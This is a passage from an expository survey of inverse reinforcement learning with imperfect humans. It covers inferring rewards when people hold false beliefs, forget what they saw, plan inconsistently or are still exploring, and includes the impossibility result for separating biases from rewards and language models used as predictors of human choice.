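and x is about 5.6. The observer concludes that the driver prefers the ring road even to a bridge that is certain to be open to traffic. A self-driving car that relied on this estimate would take the ring road on days when it knew the bridge was clear, and each time the driver would lose 3. Recording more trips would only make the observer surer of the wrong number. An observer who knew what the driver believed would solve 7 − 0.5x = 2 instead and get the right answer, 10.

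### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

The observer could learn the driver's belief by setting a task with a known reward. Suppose a delivery bonus raises the value of a quick crossing to 20 and changes nothing else. The driver now takes the bridge on 95 per cent of trips, which is a log odds of 3. If q is the driver's believed chance of a quick crossing, then 20q − 7 = 3, so q is 0.5. The observer can then use this belief in the original problem to recover the value of 10.

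Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They use the maximum causal entropy model with α at 1. For each task i, the value of an action is

Q_i(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′) ]

where V_i(s′) is the softened maximum of the action values in the next state. The difference lies in T. In ordinary IRL it is the real transition function, and the observer looks for R. Here T is the person's *internal* transition function, which describes what they believe each action will do. The observer knows R_i for a set of training tasks and looks for T.

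The observer can't find T by noting what each action led to, because that shows what the environment did and not what the person expected. The evidence is in the choice of actions. Reddy and colleagues therefore adjust Q and T together to minimise

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small when the model predicts them well. In the second sum, δ_i is the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q_i, so this term forces the values to follow from the known rewards and the supposed beliefs. The constant ρ sets how strictly it does so. When there are too many states to check each one, the program uses a random sample.

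Learning what a person believes about the environment takes more than one training task. If a person trying to reach a flag keeps pressing "left", the program could infer that they believe "left" jumps straight to the flag from anywhere. A second task with the flag in a different place rules this out, because the same button can't jump straight to both flags. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one T, so fewer beliefs fit all the tasks as more are added.

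Reddy and colleagues tried a further restriction, under which the person can be wrong about which action does what but cannot believe in impossible moves. For example, a person who presses "left" may expect to move down, if some button does move them down, but not to jump across the grid.

An observer can use the learned T in place of the real transition function in ordinary IRL to infer the reward on a new task. A machine can also use it to correct a person's controls, even when their goal is unknown. The machine predicts where the person expects their input to take them, then carries out the action that actually leads there.

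### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

The appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes tests on a 7-by-7 grid where any square could be the target. The simulated users planned almost perfectly but mixed up the four direction buttons. One user confused them in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently from square to square. With 1,000 demonstrations per training task, the program learned both users' beliefs more accurately when it had more tasks, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. Ruling out impossible moves could help with the consistent confusion but had mixed effects on the other.

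On the same grid, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm recovered them accurately when it used the learned beliefs instead of the real transition function.

In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and so kept overshooting the target. The program correctly inferred that this user expected the point to stop as soon as the thrust did. Real people make a similar mistake. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people's predictions of how objects would move were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's.

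An experiment tested whether false beliefs explain how people really play. Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each playing 45 games with assistance and 45 without. The program compared versions of the game with different physics to find the one in which people's moves would have made the most sense. The best fit was slower than the real game and had weaker forces. People played as though they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed.

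The assistance then translated each move from the slow game into the real one. People landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The average speed of the craft fell by 30 per cent, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them to keep it steady. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

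| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players rated their understanding of the task highly even without assistance, which fits the idea that they knew the goal from the start but misjudged how to reach it.

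The success of the assistance is weaker evidence that the program found people's real beliefs. A slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes, and someone with slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower than it is. A comparison with assistance that only slowed the craft by 30 per cent would have helped to separate these explanations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Whether they know the real physics hardly matters for predicting what they will do. It matters more for deciding how to help, since explaining gravity won't do much for people who already understand it.

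Each player's assistance was based on the pooled games of earlier participants rather than the player's own, because half of the players had to start with assistance, before the researchers had recorded their unassisted play. Fitting the program to each player's own games afterwards gave the same result. The players apparently made a common mistake, like some of the errors in Overcooked.

### What the method needs to know

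The goal was known throughout the Lunar Lander study, so the study did not test whether the method can infer what real people want. The evidence on inferring rewards comes only from the simulated user with scrambled buttons.

To use the method on a person whose wants are unknown, an observer needs other tasks in which the person's reward is known and the same beliefs apply. This is reasonable for someone learning to operate a robot arm, who can practise by picking up objects that an experimenter names, but harder to arrange for someone choosing a career. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the right beliefs were then usually too hard to find.

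The observer must also know the real transition function or learn it separately, and must assume that the person's beliefs don't change. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. But people improve as they play, which is why the study varied the order of its two conditions, and beliefs that improve with experience need a different model. The method also assumes that the person plans well given their beliefs, so it would misread a habit such as procrastination as a mistaken belief about the world.

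In some settings the reward is known without any experiment. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. A server's choice of direction then reveals their beliefs about the chance of winning with each kind of serve, provided those beliefs have a fairly simple form. Anderson and colleagues argue that the players serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted.

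### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Learning the rewards and the beliefs from the same behaviour would be more convenient. Herman, Gindele and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), two years before Reddy and colleagues' paper. Their framework treats the reward function, the person's beliefs about the transitions, and the real transitions as unknown, and chooses the combination that makes both the recorded actions and their recorded results most probable.

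They mainly aimed to learn more from scarce data. If travellers keep walking around a forest, that suggests the forest is hard to cross, even if nobody has recorded an attempt. They tested the idea on grids made from satellite images, where a simulated traveller moved as intended 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent of the time in forest. Joint estimation gave more accurate transition probabilities than counting recorded moves, and predicted the traveller's behaviour better, including on a second map.

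But this inference works only if the travellers are right about the forest. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues set the traveller's beliefs equal to the real transition function, so they never tested a mistaken traveller. Reddy and colleagues did, by testing a variant of the joint estimation algorithm on the user with scrambled buttons. The variant did better than acting at random but much worse than learning the beliefs separately. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the separate method uses tasks with known rewards, so the result mainly shows how valuable those tasks are.

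### Why behaviour alone can't separate them

The driver's choices between the bridge and the ring road depend only on the product qx, where q is the chance the driver assigns to a quick crossing and x is the value of one. The observer can infer from the record that this product is 5, but cannot tell whether q is 0.5 and x is 10, or q is 0.9 and x is about 5.6, however many more trips the driver makes.

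Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy consists of 30 independent probabilities, three for each state. An observer with unlimited data can learn only these 30 numbers. The reward function has 40 entries, the person's beliefs contain 360 independent probabilities, and the discount factor is also unknown, so the data are far too few to determine all 401 unknowns.

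The problem is worse than a shortage of data points. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it:

R(s, a) = log P(a | s)

Rawat and Rust use this reward to show that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly without being the true one. It also shows how little behaviour reveals about beliefs. If every future state has a value of zero, the value of the present state is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1, or zero. The solution is therefore consistent, and since all states are worth the same, it makes no difference where the person thinks an action leads. This reward function explains the record under every possible set of beliefs, so an observer who puts no limits on the reward function can't use the record to rule out any of them.

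So the observer has to rule something out in advance. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer then doesn't have to infer the beliefs, but this is also the assumption that misled the observer at the drawbridge. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without specifying a transition function, make the same assumption implicitly.

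*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research on competing firms, reports a result by An, Hu and Xiao for decisions with a deadline. They can recover people's beliefs without assuming rational expectations if the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time. The deadline helps because the last choice depends only on immediate rewards, whereas earlier choices also depend on what the person expects to happen next. For decisions without a deadline, An, Hu and Xiao need a stronger assumption, that people have correct beliefs about at least one part of the state.

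The survey also describes a study of competition between firms in which researchers found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. When they assumed unbiased beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition.

A softer approach is to treat accurate beliefs as likely rather than certain. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together, starting from a prior that favours beliefs which predict the recorded transitions well:

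P(beliefs) ∝ exp( λ Σ log T(s′ | s, a) )

The sum runs over the recorded transitions, and λ sets how accurate the observer expects the person's beliefs to be. Wei and colleagues say that without a restriction like this, an observer can't tell whether the reward is high or the person's beliefs are too optimistic. They say their prior eases the problem only "to some extent".

Their method outperformed earlier ones at controlling simulated robots from a fixed set of demonstrations. This tests imitation, but doesn't show that the inferred rewards were right. The choice of λ also brings back the original difficulty. If λ is high, the observer will treat the driver's distrust of the bridge as dislike of the crossing. If it is low, the observer can make almost any reward fit by assuming a suitable false belief. The observer can't tell which setting is right from the driver's choices between the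 two routes.

### People who forget what they saw

A person can know exactly how the environment works and still be wrong about its current state. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) gives the example of a camera drone pilot, who may misjudge what the joystick does, or may misread the picture and be wrong about where the drone is. Misreading the picture calls for a different remedy, changing what the person sees. In another Lunar Lander study, Reddy exaggerated the tilt shown on the screen by an amount fitted to each player, and players kept the craft more level.

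*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models false beliefs that come from a poor memory. Its simulated person moves through a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms holds the reward. The person can see only the nearby squares, so they have to look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct arm.

At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of vanishing from memory. The person then uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs from the remaining memories, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. Losing a memory can therefore undo an earlier conclusion. The person's policy also accounts for the forgetting. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22 per cent, but at least one of three sightings survives with probability 52 per cent, so the person benefits from looking more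 than once.

Simulated people with a perfect memory glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At a θ of 0.4, they lingered to see the object more times, and at 0.7 they set off, forgot, and went back to check. Those with no memory skipped the room and guessed. A standard observer might take the lingering and the return trips as signs that the person likes the room.

To infer θ from someone's behaviour, Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*. It starts with a set of candidate values for θ and, for each one, a collection of simulated memories. After every action by the person, the program:

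1. adds the latest observation to each simulated memory and lets some sightings vanish at the candidate's rate;
2. works out what a person with that memory would believe;
3. gives more weight to the memories, and the values of θ, that made the observed action probable.

The program therefore estimates the person's forgetfulness and current beliefs together. An exact calculation would have to include every possible history of forgetting, and the number of histories grows very quickly with each step.

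Zhu and colleagues tested 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1, with five runs each. The average error in the estimate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78, and ended at 0.0087. Some values were hard to tell apart early on. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, for a while the program could not clearly distinguish 0.4 from 0.6.

They then trained an assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them what to do. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and relied more on direct instructions when θ was 0.9 or above, because those people would forget a reminder almost immediately.

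These results show that the inference works when its assumptions are true. Zhu and colleagues used the same model of memory to produce the behaviour and to interpret it, and the true θ was always among the candidates. The program was also given the maze and the reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated, and they did not test the method on people.

The method also does not separate wants from beliefs, because it relies on a known reward, as Reddy and colleagues' does. If the reward were unknown, a person who kept returning to the bottom room might be forgetful or might enjoy being there. The assistant's reminders could help distinguish the two, since a reminder changes what the person believes without changing what they want. After a reminder, someone who had forgotten the object would head for the correct arm, while someone who liked the room would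 still go back to it.

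## People who plan inconsistently, and whether their biases can be learned

A smoker can know exactly what cigarettes do, intend to quit on Monday, and still buy a packet on Monday afternoon. False beliefs about the world don't explain this, because the problem lies in how the smoker plans. One response is to build a particular planning bias into the human model and use that model to infer the reward. A more ambitious response is to learn both the bias and the reward from behaviour, but this is impossible without extra assumptions.

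### A donut shop on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. This discounting can make people abandon their own plans, like someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising.

The discount formula alone does not determine what a person does, because a plan depends on what they expect to do later. Evans and colleagues give an action the value

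V_d(s, a) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ V_d+1(s′, a′) ]

where d is the delay counted from today, and E averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′ that the person expects to take. A *naive* planner predicts a′ with the delay at d + 1, as if their future self will weigh everything as they do today. A *sophisticated* planner resets the delay to zero when predicting a′, which is how they will really choose when the time comes. Both choose today's action by the Boltzmann formula.

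The paper's example is a walk to lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop, and an identical donut shop lies closer to the start in another direction. Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 and the cafe is worth 19.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Discounted value at the start | Discounted value one step from the donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 1.67 | |
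| Donut shop on the way | 6 | 1.43 | 5 |
| Cafe, by the short route | 8 | 2.11 | 4.75 |
| Cafe, by a longer route | 10 | 1.73 | |

A naive planner sets off for the cafe by the short route, reaches a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes the longer route to the cafe, which is still better than going to another, nearer donut shop. Without the longer route, the sophisticated planner would go straight to the nearer donut shop, even though the cafe is worth almost twice as much. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that people who understand their own bias can still act badly, because they favour their present self.

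Under the standard model, an observer has to attribute the naive planner's route to noise, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer shop and someone who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. An observer who allows for naive planning can use the route to estimate how much the person values the cafe. With these numbers, the cafe must be worth more than 15 for the person to set off towards it, and less than 20 for them to give in. The longer route narrows the range to between about 18.3 and 20.

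Evans and colleagues' program assigns probabilities to combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of planner, then updates them on the observed steps. In one test, a person chose donuts on two trips and took the long way round to the cafe on a third. The program assigned a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the cafe. A version that did not allow for inconsistent planning inferred that the person preferred donuts.

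### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check these answers against, so they asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the cafe on two earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer one.

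In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or preferred the other one. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the route only if the rewards fall in a narrow range.

For the three trips, 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the cafe. This is close to the program's 59 per cent, but with so few people it is also consistent with an even split. The walker had chosen donuts twice as often, so many people were not simply counting choices. But human judges can be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

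In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans show how an observer who ignores inconsistent planning can be misled for days. Someone has nine days to write a paper. The work has a utility of −1 on the day they do it, and finishing brings a reward that the observer has to infer. Suppose the reward is 2.4 and arrives the day after the work, and the discount rate k is 1. Judged today, working today is worth −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, while working tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. A naive planner therefore puts the work off every day until the last, when the only alternative is to get nothing.

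A consistent planner who cared about the paper would write it on the first day. After the person had put it off for six days, an observer using the standard model was very confident that the paper mattered less to them than avoiding the work. When the person finished on the last day, the observer's estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the observer now attributed the whole record to noise. An observer whose model allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

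### Biases as changes to one equation

Hyperbolic discounting is one bias among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several by writing each as a change to the Bellman update, the calculation that a perfect planner repeats until the values settle:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

| Part of the update | What changes | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
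| The maximum over actions | An average that gives exponentially more weight to better actions | Random errors |
| The probabilities P | Each is raised to a power n above 1, then rescaled | Illusion of control: the likeliest outcome seems more certain than it is |
| The probabilities P | Each is multiplied by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescaled | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
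| The reward r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | Loss aversion if c is large |
| The sum of present and future | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) | Judging an experience by its most intense moment |
| The discounting | A lower γ, only h repetitions of the update, or a hyperbolic formula | Short-sightedness or inconsistency |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, using 64 candidate reward functions, and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the observer learned more about the reward from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from a perfect planner's. Optimism was the most informative bias. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from.

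A perfect planner often behaves the same way even when details of the reward differ. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a walker on a grid of ice with a hole in it. A distant square is worth 4, and a nearby square is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner detours around the hole to the distant square in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the route what the nearby square is worth. A short-sighted walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can learn its value from a single walk.

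The short-sighted walker can also badly mislead an observer. Suppose the walker sees only the nearby square, and the observer is deciding whether the nearby square is worth 1 and the distant one 4, or the reverse. The walker would go to the nearby square either way, so the walk should leave the odds even. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β at 1, and ignores slips and discounting, calculates that the walk has a probability of 95 per cent if the nearby square is worth 4 and 5 per cent if it is worth 1. One walk moves the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the nearby square being worth more, and a second moves them to 400 to 1. If the distant square is in fact the one worth 4, a machine that used this inference to fetch things for the walker would go to the wrong square.

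In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational hurt the observer's inference far more than the biases themselves helped or hurt it under a correct model. With the wrong model, the observer sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Part of the loss may come from the observer's assumed β of 10, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β harms inference.

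An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. An observer who modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting, when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, also did better.

The finding that biases can help inference is less useful than it sounds. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative strength, and extreme strengths usually made inference worse. In their driving simulation, the observer had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to maintaining speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way for all four weights, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead let the observer narrow the four weights to about two, but only because that driver left the road to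 overtake when the weight was high.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

All of these observers knew what kind of bias to look for, but researchers don't have a complete list of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a machine can't work out both a person's biases and their reward from behaviour alone, however long it watches.

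They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer who has seen everything knows the person's policy π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The planner p that returns π for every reward function satisfies it, which proves the theorem.

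Take the gym member who goes home without exercising. A sensible observer would say that this person wants to be fit and is bad at resisting immediate comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for three other pairs that fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the gym member |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to buy memberships and go home, and plans perfectly |
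| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates doing both, and always makes the worst choice |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |

The sensible explanation can also be reversed. If p and R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of any reward function before applying p. The gym member would then want to be unfit but plan as if they wanted to be fit.

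Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity remains even if the observer watches the person in different environments, because π can already include what the person would do in all of them, and every pair predicts that behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that acts on what it infers. The result implies that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that the observations can't rule out.

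### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often find that many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing the sensible explanation adds only two sign changes, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps to distinguish someone who wants to be fit from someone who wants the opposite.

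Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. People disagree about this between and within cultures, and their own opinions change over time. A program that reproduces the policy need not contain any of these judgements. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. If evolution produced brains with something like separate wants and planning mechanisms, the shortest program for human behaviour might describe those mechanisms, and the sensible pair might then be among the simplest too. Even then, it would be at most a few lines of code shorter than its rivals.

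Simplicity doesn't reveal what a person wants even if the measure of simplicity includes running time, or if we look for the simplest planner or the simplest reward function separately. The person who wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function, and the gym member who plans perfectly has a very simple planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Examining how a person reasons might help. If a poker player calls a bet with a strong hand, their behaviour in that round may not show whether they want to win the money or to let a charming opponent win it. The steps of their reasoning might show this, but only if the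 observer can tell what each step refers to.

The smoker is a less contrived case. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because they are in denial about the risks. The theory that this person values smoking predicts their behaviour correctly in a very wide range of situations. Most people would still say that an assistant shouldn't keep offering the smoker cigarettes, and they would base this on their own experience of addiction rather than on a better prediction of the smoker's behaviour.

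### Learning a bias with some help

The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, so the practical question is how much can be learned with modest ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried two, each combined with the assumption that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is structured like a repeated Bellman update, but training can change the details of that update, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular person. The program can also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches the observed behaviour.

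In the first method, the observer knows the person's rewards on some tasks. The program trains the network on those tasks, then uses it to infer rewards on the others. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards in the same way to learn beliefs. The second method has no known rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. The program first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from good planning makes the program less likely to settle on reversed explanations.

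Shah and colleagues tested 12 simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids. Six chose without noise: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who misjudged where their moves would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. The table gives the average reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

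| How the program modelled the person | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adapts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation for a near-perfect planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

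Learning the planner was the safest choice for an observer who didn't know what kind of person they were watching. Its gains over assuming Boltzmann rationality were largest for inconsistent planners. For a noisy naive discounter, training on known rewards raised the score from 77 to 98.5 per cent.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact calculation. That is true for the people without noise, for whom the exact calculation scored 96 per cent despite ignoring their biases, but not for the noisy ones, for whom it scored only 48 per cent. The experiment didn't include an exact calculation that allowed for noise, which would have been a better test of whether learning the bias is worthwhile.

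They also ran the program without starting it from perfect planning, so it could settle on any planner and rewards that fitted. Its accuracy in predicting the perfect planner's moves on new maps rose from 64 to 72 per cent, but a machine that used the inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum, down from 88.5. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads one to expect this failure. An observer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the worse program.

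Both assumptions are harder to justify for real people. Shah and colleagues point out that people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. If they do, a bias learned on one task won't carry over to another. It is reasonable to assume that someone walking to a shop acts near-optimally, but much less reasonable to assume this of someone saving for retirement.

### Errors before the planner matters

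Shah and colleagues gave their program a person's complete policy on each map. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a real observer has far less information, and can make mistakes before even considering bias.

One difficulty is establishing what the person did. Videos and books contain a lot of human behaviour, but they don't label it as states and actions. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the observer has to decide whether hitting back was a choice that reflects what the pilot wants.

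Records of behaviour also tend to be too short or incomplete. Internet companies have brief records of many people, and longer ones that cover only what people do online. Such a record may show a student's reading for a course but not the exam and job that follow, so the observer doesn't see what the reading was for.

Long plans make rewards hard to infer even when the record of behaviour is complete. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the first model. An observer who picks the model with the better predictions would then pick the wrong reward. The mistake would show up if a shortcut to the goal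 appeared, since the person would take it and the chosen model would predict that they carry on with the boring task.

### Language models as human models

Researchers now have much larger records of human choice, and language models that can learn from them. The simplest way to use these models is to ask them what people would do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tried this on 9,831 choices between gambles, with models from 2024. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people do.

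Liu and colleagues also asked language models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people make about each other. This does not show that they are correct, because psychologists have found that people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are. The agreement between Evans and colleagues' program and its human judges is therefore weaker evidence of the program's accuracy than it appears, although those judges did allow for temptation.

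*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 on text records of more than 10 million choices made by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the choice that people made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also predicted well in some kinds of experiment that were not in its training data.

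Centaur predicts each choice from the person's earlier choices, which is easier than producing human behaviour from scratch. Binz and colleagues report that it also behaves like people when given only its own earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, found that Centaur sometimes failed to switch at all in a task where the better option changes partway through. The original Llama model, which predicted people less accurately, changed its choices in a more human way.

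Critics also dispute what Centaur is a model of. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about the experiments continues, rather than taking part in them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur lacks visual, spatial and motor abilities, which a model of drivers would need.

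For inferring rewards, the more important limitation is that Centaur predicts people's choices, not what they want. It might still be useful, because the instructions in many of the experiments tell participants what earns points or money, so Centaur has learned from something close to the known rewards that helped Shah and colleagues. An observer could describe several possible goals in words, use Centaur to estimate how likely the person's choices would be under each, and update by Bayes' rule. Binz and colleagues did not test this. It would work only if Centaur's predictions changed with the goal in the same way people's choices do, and its trouble when the better option switches gives some reason to doubt that they would. The observer would also be assuming that people pursue what matters to them with the same biases they show when collecting points in a laboratory.

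## People who are still learning what they want or how to get it

A person's behaviour can change because their wants change, or because they get better at finding or achieving what they wanted all along. If the wants stay fixed, even clumsy early choices are evidence about them, but the observer has to allow for what the person didn't yet know.

Suppose a new subscriber to a film service watches two thrillers, two comedies, two romances, two horror films and two documentaries, and after that only thrillers. The viewer would always have enjoyed thrillers most, but had to find this out. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and assumes that the viewer isn't learning, concludes after ten films that the viewer likes all five genres equally. After 20 films, the viewer has watched 12 thrillers and two films from each other genre, so the observer infers that the reward for thrillers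 is higher by log 6, or about 1.8. After 100 films, the inferred difference is log 46, or about 3.8. The estimate keeps growing, although the viewer's tastes haven't changed, because the observer takes each additional thriller as evidence of a stronger preference when the viewer has only stopped exploring.

The observer also misreads the genres that the viewer gave up. It counts the two romances the viewer watched as evidence that the viewer prefers romances to westerns, which the viewer has never tried. But someone who tries romances twice and never goes back probably didn't enjoy them much, while westerns could still become a favourite.

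### What exploration reveals

The simplest model of the film viewer is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. The person repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. They learn about an option only by choosing it. Their *regret* is the total reward they lose by not choosing the best option every time. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

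Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that a person who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. An expert who always picks thrillers reveals only that thrillers are best. A person who is still learning may take a long time to give up a genre that is nearly as good, so the timing of their choices can show how much worse the other genres are.

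One common learning rule, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. In a standard version, the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. Suppose T is 1,000, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learner who has watched 800 thrillers and 50 horror films now switches back to horror. The bonuses are 0.13 for thrillers and 0.53 for horror. The two totals must be almost equal at the switch, so the learner's average enjoyment must be about 0.39 higher for thrillers than for horror. An observer who knows the rule can work this out without seeing the rewards.

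Guo and colleagues prove that no method can estimate an option's reward very precisely from the behaviour of a learner who rarely tries it. In the worst case, the average error is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the option, so halving this limit takes four times as many tries. Efficient learners soon stop trying bad options, so they reveal less about them.

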